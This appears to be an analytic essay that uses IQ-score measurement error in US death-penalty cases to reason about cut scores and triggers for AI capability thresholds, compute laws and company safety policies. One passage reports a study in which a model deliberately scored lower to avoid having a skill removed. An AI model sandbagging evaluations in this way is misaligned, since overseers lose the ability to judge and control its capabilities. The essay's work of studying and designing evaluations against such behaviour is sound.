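People's scores vary when they take a test more than once. The Court listed some reasons, including health, practice, the examiner's manner and lucky guesses. Psychometricians write an observed score as a *true score*, the average a person would get over endless independent repetitions, plus a random error. If the two are unrelated, their variances add up to the variance of observed scores, SD². A test's **reliability** is the share of that variance that comes from true scores. Errors account for the rest, so

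error variance = SD² × (1 − reliability)

standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so a test with a reliability of 0.95 has a standard error of 15 × √0.05, or about 3.35 points. If errors follow a bell curve, 95 percent of observed scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true score. An observed score of 72 therefore has a 95 percent band of about 65 to 79, which spans the legal cutoff.

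The best tests are somewhat more reliable. The Court cited an average standard error of 2.16 points for the WAIS-IV, which implies a reliability of about 0.98. It also followed psychiatry's rule of thumb of allowing five points either way, and so treated Hall's score of 71 as a range from 66 to 76.

None of this covers errors in what the test measures. A true score is only the average someone would get over many tests of the same kind. If those tests are always slightly unfair to someone, their true score includes that unfairness, and a very reliable test will reproduce it.

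#### A wider line and a second stage

*Hall* kept the threshold at 70 but allowed a person with a score of 75 or below to present other evidence. In effect, this is a screening line five points above the threshold, followed by a fuller examination. With a standard error of 2.5 points, Florida's rule would have excluded about half of people whose true score was exactly 70, while a screening line at 75 excludes about 2 percent of them.

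In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this to Bobby James Moore, whose accepted scores were 74 and 78. The error range for the 74 was 69 to 79, so the Texas court had to look beyond the scores. It had dismissed the lower part of the range because Moore's apparent depression during the test and history of academic failure could have lowered his score. The Supreme Court said that additional sources of error in one person's test can't narrow the test's own error range.

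The second stage examines adaptive functioning, meaning how well a person handles the conceptual, social and practical demands of ordinary life. At 13, Moore could barely tell the time and did not understand that subtraction reverses addition. Evidence like this comes from school records, relatives and past behavior, so it doesn't share all the errors of an IQ test. It also bears more directly on the reasons for the rule. The Court had exempted people with intellectual disability partly because they have more trouble controlling impulses and are more likely to confess falsely, and an IQ test measures neither.

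The Texas court counted Moore's improved behavior in prison as an adaptive strength, but clinicians warn against judging people by how they manage in a controlled setting. The same warning applies to an AI system that evaluators have watched only in a test environment. A safety test with an automatic score therefore needs a second stage, such as trials with real users or records of what the system has done in actual use. Those records should count for more if they come from the conditions the threshold covers.

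A second stage does not guarantee a consistent outcome. *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case* (Totenberg, 2026) reports that Victor Saldaño will probably be executed even though experts for both the defense and the state found him ineligible.

### How to weigh several scores

Alabama sentenced Joseph Clifton Smith to death for a 1997 murder. He had scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74 on five IQ tests, and the lower courts found him intellectually disabled after considering his adaptive functioning. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) was supposed to settle how courts should weigh several scores, but on May 21 the justices dismissed the case as "improvidently granted", meaning they should not have taken it. The vote was 5 to 4, according to The Arc's *Hamm v. Smith Explained*. The dismissal set no rule for weighing several scores and left in place the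 decision that spares Smith from execution.

The opinions discuss several possible methods, which give different answers for the same five numbers.

| Method | Result for Smith |
|---|---|
| Highest score | 78 |
| Average | 74.6 |
| Median | 74 |
| Overlap of the scores' ranges, at five points either way | 73 to 77 |
| Composite score, assuming that the tests correlate at 0.9 | 73.5 |
| Lower end of the lowest score's range | 69 |

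The composite is lower than the average because consistently low scores are rarer than a single low score. If five tests correlate at 0.9, the average of a person's five scores has a standard deviation of 15 × √((1 + 4 × 0.9)/5), or 14.4. Smith's average is 25.4 points below 100. Rescaling to a standard deviation of 15 puts the composite 25.4 × 15/14.4, or about 26.5, points below 100.

An association of disability specialists told the Court that a group of scores far from 100 suggests a true score even farther away, and mistakenly attributed this to regression to the mean, which moves estimates toward the average. For someone drawn at random from the population, the best estimate from a single 72 is 100 − 0.95 × 28, or 73.4. The composite calculation better supports the association's conclusion.

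Only the last method in the table puts Smith below 70, and it is the weakest. An appeals court seemed to adopt it in 2023, and Justice Samuel Alito objected in his dissent that it could let one bad day outweigh any number of good results. This risk grows with the number of tests. If a person's true score is 78 and the standard error is 3, the chance that at least one score has a range that reaches down to 70 is 5 percent with one test, 22 percent with five and 39 percent with ten.

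Alito would accept a composite, a median or an expert's judgment of where the scores cluster. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who supported the dismissal, points out that none of the experts in Smith's case had combined the scores in any of these ways. All had considered the scores together with other evidence. Sotomayor defends that approach by quoting *Hall*'s statement that intellectual disability is "a condition, not a number". The other evidence was also mixed. PBS's *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama's bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability* reports that Smith read at a fourth-grade level at the time of the crime, while Justice Clarence Thomas, in his dissent, cites a later test that put Smith's reading at an eleventh-grade level.

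#### Errors that repetition does not remove

Averaging reduces only the errors that are independent from test to test. If each test has a standard error of 3.35 and all the error is independent, the average of five has a standard error of 3.35/√5, or 1.5. Smith's 95 percent band would then be 71.7 to 77.5, entirely above the line. If all five tests also share an error with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, perhaps because their norms are out of date, the standard error of the average becomes √(1.5² + 2.5²), or 2.9, and the band widens to 68.9 to 80.3. The chance that Smith's true score is 70 or below rises from about 0.1 percent to about 6 percent. Even a thousand more tests with the same shared error would leave a standard error of 2.5.

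The justices also disagreed about how much certainty to require, which no method of averaging the scores can resolve. Alito argues that Smith had to prove that his IQ *is* 70 or lower, not that it *could be*. A 6 percent chance clearly fails that standard, but someone who considers a wrongful execution far worse than a wrongful life sentence may find it unacceptably high.

### Keeping the scale up to date

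An IQ of 100 means average performance in the sample that the publisher tested at a particular time. Raw performance rose during much of the twentieth century, by about three IQ points per decade in many countries. Psychologists call this the **Flynn effect**. An old test compares people with a lower-performing sample, which inflates their scores. At that rate, a score of 74 on norms that are 20 years old corresponds to about 68 on current ones. Without new norms or a correction, a prisoner's eligibility for execution could depend on which edition of a test the examiner used.

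An AI tier that uses human percentiles has the same problem. People may get better at a task because they have learned from AI tools, or worse because they no longer practice it. A system's percentile could then change even if its answers stayed the same. A trigger for dangerous ability should therefore use a fixed standard of performance, unless the danger depends on how the system compares with people.

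AI benchmarks also drift when their questions and answers spread online and enter training data, because scores then rise even if ability doesn't. Publishing a new set of questions solves that problem, but the old cut score may represent a different level of ability on the new set. Evaluators can link the two sets by giving both to the same group of models. If models that scored 60 on the old set average 48 on the new one, the cut score should move from 60 to 48 to keep the threshold at the same level of ability.

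### Sources of error in AI tests

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can score differently on two runs. Evaluators can reduce this error by repeating the test, but that doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions. If a model has an even chance of answering each question correctly on a 100-question test, its score will vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. If it instead gets the same 50 questions right every time, its score won't vary between runs, but it would still vary by about 5 points across different sets of 100 questions drawn at random from a pool in which it can answer half. A developer who reports only the variation between runs would give this second model a standard error of zero.

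Shared errors are often larger than either of these. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes two results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Both come from ARC Prize, the organization behind ARC-AGI-3. The model scored 70.3 percent on the test's standard set-up and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, and ARC Prize verified the perfect score. With a cut score of 85 percent, the model would fall below the cut on the standard set-up and above it on the adapted one. Repeating the test on one set-up, however many times, would not have revealed the result on the other.

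The standard set-up treats every developer's models alike, so its result suits a ranking. A threshold for dangerous ability is usually about what a determined user could get from the system, and such a user would adapt the set-up, so the result from an adapted set-up suits a threshold. The cut score should therefore come with a description of the test conditions, including the tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget and any supporting software. Without those details, a score of 85 percent is hard to interpret, just as an IQ is when the test isn't named.

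#### Ability that the test fails to bring out

**Elicitation** is evaluators' term for getting a model to show what it can do, through better instructions, tools or a little extra training. Poor elicitation makes a score too low. In experiments by Charlie Snell and colleagues, further training on a task brought out abilities in models that would otherwise have seemed too weak to have them, which suggests that much ability can stay hidden.

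Alito makes a related point about IQ tests, citing psychologists who consider higher scores more informative because anxiety, tiredness and lack of effort mostly lower performance. Lucky guesses can raise a score, though, and Sotomayor notes that experts dispute the claim. The argument is stronger for AI systems if they haven't seen the questions before. If five reasonable set-ups give scores of 40, 45, 50, 52 and 70, the system can reach 70 when someone finds the right approach, and the average of 51 describes the evaluators' attempts more than the system's ability.

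Taking the best result overestimates the model's score. If a model's true score is 50 and the standard error is 5, the best of ten runs will average almost 58. Evaluators can avoid this by using one set of questions to find the best set-up and a fresh set to measure the score.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and change its answers. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), the evaluation group Apollo Research gave models multiplication problems along with files about what would happen afterwards. According to some files, developers would remove the skill from any model that scored above 50 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered nearly all the problems correctly when the files gave a reason to score high, but only about a third when a high score would lead to this removal, which put it below the cut score even though its ability had not changed.

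Standard errors don't account for deliberate underperformance, because that error is not random. Courts look for school records from before the crime partly because a prisoner facing execution can have the same incentive to score low on an intelligence test. Evaluators can compare a model's results with those of its earlier versions, or check whether a little extra training produces a suspiciously large improvement. A high score is still good evidence of ability if the questions are new to the model, but a low score is weak evidence that the ability is missing if the model may have recognized the test.

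#### Benchmarks that run out of room

A benchmark becomes saturated when the best systems get nearly everything right. Under the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, for a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a rise from 48 to 52 percent reflects a gain of about 1.6 points in capability, while a rise from 95 to 99 percent reflects a gain of about 16.5 points. Near the ceiling, a small error in the score therefore becomes a large error in estimated capability. If the cut score is set there, a few questions with wrong official answers could keep even a perfect system below it. A system that scores 100 percent is above the range the test can measure, and the test can't be used to estimate how far above.

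An evaluator should choose questions whose difficulty is close to the threshold, so that the test best separates systems near it. This may make the test less useful for ranking the strongest models, which is a good reason not to take a cut score from a public leaderboard.

#### Many cut scores at once

Requiring a system to pass several tests makes it more likely to fail when it deserves to pass. Zieky and Perie point out that if students must pass every part of an exam separately, the least reliable part controls the result. Suppose a system deserves to pass ten tests and has a 90 percent chance of passing each. If the errors are independent, it has a 35 percent chance of passing them all. A scheme that defines a level by the minimum of ten scores will therefore often rate a system too low.

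A danger trigger that a high score on any one of ten tests can set off is prone to false alarms. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a harmless system has about a 40 percent chance of setting off at least one. Evaluators can check an alarm by using new questions to retest the ability that set it off. Raising every cut score would also reduce false alarms, but evaluators would miss more dangers.

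### When to act below the threshold

Moving a cut score makes one kind of mistake less likely and another more likely. For a trigger that requires safeguards, the mistakes are imposing them on a system below the threshold (a false alarm) and failing to impose them on a system above it (a miss). How far to move the cut score depends on how serious each mistake is.

Let p be the probability that the system is over the threshold, given all the evidence. Let C_false alarm and C_miss be the costs of the two mistakes. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false alarm, because it is a mistake only if the system is below the threshold. Waiting has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is the better choice when

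p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false alarm

Rearranging gives

p > C_false alarm/(C_false alarm + C_miss)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer should act when p exceeds 50 percent. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. Zieky and Perie use the same reasoning for exams. If passing an unqualified person is twice as bad as failing a qualified one, the cut score should be the score at which 67 percent of test-takers are qualified. If it is three times as bad, the figure is 75 percent.

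To turn the probability into a score, suppose that errors follow a bell curve with a standard error of 3.35 points and that the evaluator has no other information about the system. The true score then has a 10 percent chance of being more than 1.28 standard errors above the observed one. The action line is therefore 1.28 × 3.35, or about 4.3 points, below the threshold. If the threshold is 100, the developer should act at an observed score of 95.7 or higher.

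| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Act when p exceeds | Distance below the threshold, standard error 3.35 | Distance below the threshold, standard error 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 times | 33% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 times | 25% | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 9 times | 10% | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| 19 times | 5% | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| 99 times | 1% | 7.8 | 3.5 |

A more precise test lets a developer wait longer without accepting more risk. This gives developers a reason to pay for better tests, as long as the standard error includes the errors that repeating the test can't reveal. A developer who counts only the variation between runs could use the last column instead of the third, which is the correct one.

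Known bias needs a separate correction. If the standard set-up usually underestimates ability by 5 points, the action line in the nine-to-one case should be 9.3 points below the threshold. A wider margin can't fully protect against a model that deliberately scores low, because it could aim below the new line too.

Other evidence can move the action line in the opposite direction. Suppose that, before the test, experience with similar models suggested a true score about 10 points below the threshold, with a standard deviation of 5. Combining that estimate with an observed score 4.3 points below the threshold reduces p from 10 percent to about 1.5 percent. The action line is then only about 0.7 points below the threshold. This reasoning is sound if the new model resembles the earlier ones, but a new training method could make it badly wrong.

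How to weigh a false alarm against a miss is a value judgment, as it is in the IQ cases. A developer bears much of the harm from a false alarm, while outsiders may bear most of the harm from a miss, so the two could weigh these errors very differently given the same evidence. The weighting also depends on the duty. Running another week of tests is much less disruptive than stopping a training run, so the same threshold can justify a low action line for further testing and a higher one for a halt.

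## Choosing what should trigger a duty

Before setting a threshold that triggers a duty, a developer or regulator has to decide what to measure. They can measure a system's general ability, its results on tests for particular dangers, the computing power used to train it, or its effects in the world.

| Trigger | When the answer becomes available | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
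| General level or capability index | After training, often from existing benchmarks | May warn of dangers nobody has thought to test | Can miss a single dangerous skill |
| Test of a specific danger | After training, if evaluators have a good test | Closest link to the harm | Expensive, and covers only the dangers someone foresaw |
| Training compute | Before training begins | Cheap to check | Doesn't show what the model can do |
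| Observed effects | Once people use the system | Needs no theory of how ability leads to harm | The harm may come first |

Lawmakers have mostly chosen compute, while the leading AI companies have mostly chosen specific dangers.

### Compute lines in law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For most language models it is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

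| Law | Compute line | Main duties above the line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Duties apply since August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish information about the model and report critical safety incidents; companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
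| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report an incident | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

The model in the example would be above the European threshold and far below the American ones. Exceeding the European threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can try to rebut, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

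A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will need before it starts, so a compute threshold can impose duties before a dangerous model exists, which no test of ability can do. But the threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below even the European threshold. A compute threshold also does not count the compute that a model uses to work on problems after training.

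These faults matter less if the threshold only determines who has to run further tests. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold then just has to do some extra testing. A dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious error, and this becomes more likely the longer legislators leave the threshold unchanged.

### What the companies' thresholds require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds:

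- **Known chemical or biological weapons.** The system can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage.
- **Novel chemical or biological weapons.** A well-funded team could use the system in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.
- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** People rely heavily on the system and give it access to sensitive assets, and it's plausible that it could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
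- **Automated research.** The system can do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons development, energy or AI itself.

The sabotage threshold depends partly on how people use a system. A company could cross it by giving an existing model more access, without training a new one. "Levels of AGI" (Morris et al.) similarly treats autonomy as a separate scale from ability.

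The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with a High and a Critical level for each. A model that reaches High needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, and the kind of reasoning a model would need to undermine human control.

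All three companies have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, so their wording is easy to compare.

| Company | Wording | What crossing it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities" | Ambitious security research, full logs of AI development, systematic alignment tests, external review |
| OpenAI (High) | "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | Security controls and other safeguards before deployment |
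| Google DeepMind | "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Stronger protection of the model's weights, and a review of the safety case before release or large-scale internal use |

OpenAI's threshold concerns the help each researcher gets, while the other two concern the speed of progress. OpenAI's Critical level also includes a much stricter test of speed. A new generation of models would have to arrive in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace would have to last for several months. Doubling the speed of progress would therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's Critical level.

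Anthropic's thresholds are also weaker triggers than they used to be. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to add a set list of safeguards before deploying a model that had passed a threshold. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For automated research, the recommendations include security strong enough to stop the best-resourced attackers, and controls that would restrain even the company's chief executive. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", since a careful company that stopped alone might let less careful ones set the pace of development.

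Some firm duties remain. If a model crosses the automated-research threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report that covers the model and has significant redactions. If Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

### How well general ability predicts dangerous ability

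Testing every model for every danger is expensive, and no tests exist for dangers nobody has foreseen. A general index of capability would be a cheaper substitute if dangerous abilities correlated strongly with it.

High correlations are less useful here than they sound. Suppose a regulator flags the 10 percent of models with the highest general scores, hoping to catch the 10 percent that are best at some dangerous skill. If both scores follow a bell curve, the share of those models it catches depends on the correlation between the scores, as follows.

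| Correlation between the index and the dangerous skill | Share of the most dangerous models that the flag catches |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% |
| 0.7 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 69% |

Ordinary benchmarks often correlate at around 0.7. At that level, the regulator would catch fewer than half of the most dangerous models. Even at 0.9, the regulator would have to flag the top 24 percent of models on the index to catch 95 percent of the most dangerous ones. The index can still work as an alarm, but the regulator has to set the threshold low and accept that most flagged models will be safe.

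There is little direct evidence about dangerous skills, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, offer one useful comparison. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them was about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), found roughly twice that gap in cybersecurity. A regulator who relied on the general figure would expect downloadable models to match today's best closed models at hacking by about March 2027, rather than in June or July, as the cybersecurity figure suggests.

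The difference between the two estimates is uncertain because they come from different methods. Raschka used general benchmark scores from the company Artificial Analysis, and Epoch AI looked at cybersecurity about seven weeks earlier, when different models may have been in the lead. If the difference is real, the general index would give a false alarm in this case, which is safer than a missed warning. It would not necessarily err in the same direction for biology.

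#### The laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues directly measured how much AI models help with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. In a real laboratory, the participants then attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

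Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 percent), a difference that is far from statistically significant. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, for instance, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it. Pooling the tasks, the team estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

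The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it can't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. So few people finished that the true completion rate with AI could have been nearly double the rate without it. The models are also well over a year old. The trial has little bearing on Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which concerns skilled teams with millions of dollars.

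A high score on written questions may be a poor trigger for a duty, because a novice can get a correct explanation from a model and still contaminate a cell culture. Trials with real people test something much closer to the harm, but they take months, and developers have usually released stronger models by the time the results are out.

#### Floors and spikes

Morris and colleagues suggest in their paper on jaggedness that both a system's general floor and its highest peaks should be watched. They expect a model with a very low floor to have limited effects even if it is excellent at a few things, since acting on a strength usually takes some memory and planning. A very uneven system may also need people to fill its gaps, which makes it less likely to escape their control. But unevenness could also make accidents more likely if a system has great skill in one field and too little common sense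 to use it safely.

The paper acknowledges that one skill could become dangerous while the floor doesn't move at all, so watching only the floor could miss the danger. It singles out AI research as a case where this could happen. Much of that work is engineering, so a model that was excellent at writing code but poor at having ideas could still remove a major bottleneck. The paper makes these arguments without data on how often floors or peaks have preceded harm.

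### Anthropic's AI research threshold

Events in the autumn of 2026 tested a threshold based on the speed of progress. Anthropic's policy provides two ways to meet the automated-research threshold for AI. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other has several conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the baseline rate. The baseline is whichever is higher of two figures: the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
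2. Automation could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress is harder than doubling researchers' output. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much training compute and three times as much efficiency, for a combined ninefold "effective" gain (3 × 3). Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain, so a company progressing at double speed has to achieve that in one year.

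Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this implies for the researchers. If training compute still only triples, efficiency has to improve by a factor of 81/3, or 27. That is three years of ordinary improvement in one. Better algorithms also depend on experiments, which use computing power. In a simple model where labor and computing power matter equally,

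rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labor × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling the rate takes nine times as much research labor. Cotra puts the range at four to nine times. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings the estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people judge their own productivity poorly. In May, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly for this reason.

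#### METR's estimate

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They used Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

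| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Estimate that includes models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later improvement look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The data mostly come from tasks with clear answers, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that AI may not have improved as much at messier work.

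METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of it. How close that comes to the threshold depends on whether the baseline is the old rate of progress or the rate expected now without AI. If progress is 1.9 times the old rate and AI causes 80 percent of the increase, progress without AI would run at 1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 1.18 times the old rate. Actual progress is then only about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI. On this stricter reading, with the same 80 percent share, Anthropic would meet the threshold only at about 2.7 times the old rate. But the second condition requires only that automation explain a substantial part of the doubling, which would make little sense if the first condition already excluded all other causes. The looser reading, which sets the threshold at 2.0 times the old rate,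 therefore seems closer to what the policy intends.

Even then, the estimate is almost exactly at the threshold. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the acceleration was below a factor of 2, but in the private version of the same report it called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic may already have crossed the threshold by July 15, and agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models at that date was low. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the public evidence shows that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

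The risk is essentially the same at 1.97 and 2.00. METR's interval implies a somewhat more than one-in-three chance that the true figure was above 2, which would justify acting if a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm.

#### Met by expectation

Anthropic disclosed its decision in the documents for its stock-market listing. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions. In the first, dated October 26, Anthropic warned that it might notice a major acceleration only after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already occurred once and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than the behavior of its current models.

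A good reason to let expectations trigger a duty is that benchmark results show the effect of research that finished months earlier, so a company that waits for a clear trend will act late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's explanation was that the material could speed up its competitors. This may well be true, but it means that only the company can confirm whether the trigger has been met.

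The policy also has a gap. Its firmest duties apply to a "highly capable" *model*, defined as one that crosses the automated-research threshold, but a rate of progress belongs to a company and can't easily be assigned to a model. The day before the November filing, Anthropic judged in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model had not met the threshold, though with some uncertainty. So Anthropic has met the threshold, but perhaps none of its models has. The filing says only that the company is evaluating the implications.

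More direct measures of AI research might help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures can change before benchmark scores do, and an evaluator inside the company could check them without publishing a forecast. They would need careful definitions, because a company could raise the share of work that AI performs just by having it write code that nobody needs.

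### Why a rate is a different instrument from a level

A level trigger depends on how capable a system is, and a rate trigger depends on how quickly capability is growing. For example, two companies might have scores on something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the normal rate of growth is 10 points a year.

| | Score now | Growth per year | Level trigger at 155 | Rate trigger at 20 points a year |
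|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 160 | 10 | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Company B | 140 | 20 | Not crossed | Crossed |

Company A has the more dangerous model today. Company B will reach 155 in nine months and match A in two years. The rate trigger is a false alarm if B is growing quickly only because it is copying A's methods. But if AI is doing B's research, the trigger warns of a danger that no current score would show.

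The rate of progress matters because safeguards take time. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days. If progress doubled in speed, a six-month gap between reports would cover what used to take a year. A trigger based on capability level could therefore be set correctly and still leave too little time to respond.

Rates are harder to measure than single scores because a rate depends on two scores, each with its own error. If each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the difference between them has a standard error of 2 × √2, or about 2.8. Over a year, growth of 20 ± 2.8 points is easy to tell from the normal 10. Over three months, the same model gains 5 ± 2.8 points, which is 20 ± 11 at a yearly rate, and the evaluator can't tell whether growth has sped up. A company must wait many months for a reliable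 answer or rely on expectations.

The choice of scale also matters more for a trigger based on the rate of progress. Suppose the longest task a model can complete doubles every six months, from one hour to two, then four, then eight. Progress is steady when measured in doublings, but when it is measured in hours, the rate itself doubles every six months, so a trigger that fires whenever the rate doubles would keep firing. A trigger set at a level, such as eight hours, avoids this problem because models reach that level at the same time on either scale.

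The rate of progress can also fall again. If company B's progress returns to normal after a year, its models keep the extra 10 points, but a duty tied to the rate would lapse and leave them without safeguards. It makes more sense for a high rate to trigger more frequent testing, faster reporting and outside inspection, and for a model's safeguards to depend on what it can do. A pause in development could reasonably depend on both the rate and the model's capabilities.

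### Objections to fixed thresholds

One objection is that nobody knows enough to write thresholds in advance. Anthropic largely accepts this. It says in its policy that it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a line or which safeguards will then be enough, so it asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe. The drawback of this flexibility is that the company judges its own argument. Anthropic admits that companies may differ greatly over what counts as good risk assessment, and thinks outside bodies should eventually decide. Until they exist, a crude fixed line has the advantage that everyone can see when a company has crossed it.

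If one company stops at a threshold and its competitors don't, the world may be no safer. This is a serious argument against a promise to stop alone, but a much weaker one against thresholds in law, which bind competitors too. It also doesn't apply to duties that burden a company little, such as publishing a test result or giving an evaluator access.

If the only threshold is set at the most extreme danger, everything below it may be left without a rule. METR made this criticism in May, when it found that Anthropic's case for low risk overlooked how much AI could speed up research well before it could automate all of it. Having several thresholds, with light duties at the lower ones, solves this. Anthropic notes in its policy that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might sensibly trigger less demanding measures, but it hasn't yet added any for automated research.

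Companies may also try to stay just below a threshold, by training with slightly less compute or by redefining the threshold when they get close. Graduated duties reduce the incentive to do this, because crossing any one threshold adds a smaller burden. But a company can still rewrite a voluntary policy unless someone else controls the threshold.

### What each model of ability suggests

If a single factor dominates, a general index is a useful early warning. Developers already have the scores, and a rise in the general factor should raise most of the dangerous abilities, including ones that no test covers yet. The warning should trigger only testing, because a regulator who flags the top quarter of models to catch nearly all of the dangerous ones will mostly flag safe ones, and imposing strict security on them all would be wasteful.

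Where specific factors matter, each danger needs its own test. In a bifactor model, training an AI system heavily to find software flaws could raise one group factor, and the danger with it, while barely changing the general score. Specific tests are most urgent after that kind of training. They can also spare a company unnecessary duties when a system has a high general score but lacks the dangerous skill.

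If abilities form a network in which they support one another, missing abilities are worth watching, because filling one gap may improve several others. A model's current scores would then understate what it could soon do. Missing abilities also matter because some tasks require several abilities. Suppose an attack has three stages, each requiring a different ability, and a model's chances of completing them are 90, 90 and 10 percent. If the stages are independent, the attack succeeds about 8 percent of the time. Raising the chance of completing the weakest stage to 60 percent would increase the overall success rate to 49 percent, while perfecting the two strong abilities would increase it only to 10 percent.

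Adding long-term memory is an obvious candidate for a trigger, since GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories and many harmful projects last for weeks. Under a network model, a developer who gave a strong system functioning long-term memory should repeat all the tests of dangerous abilities that depend on it, even if the general index rose by only a point or two. Neither a compute threshold nor a fixed capability level would provide a trigger based on a change in design.

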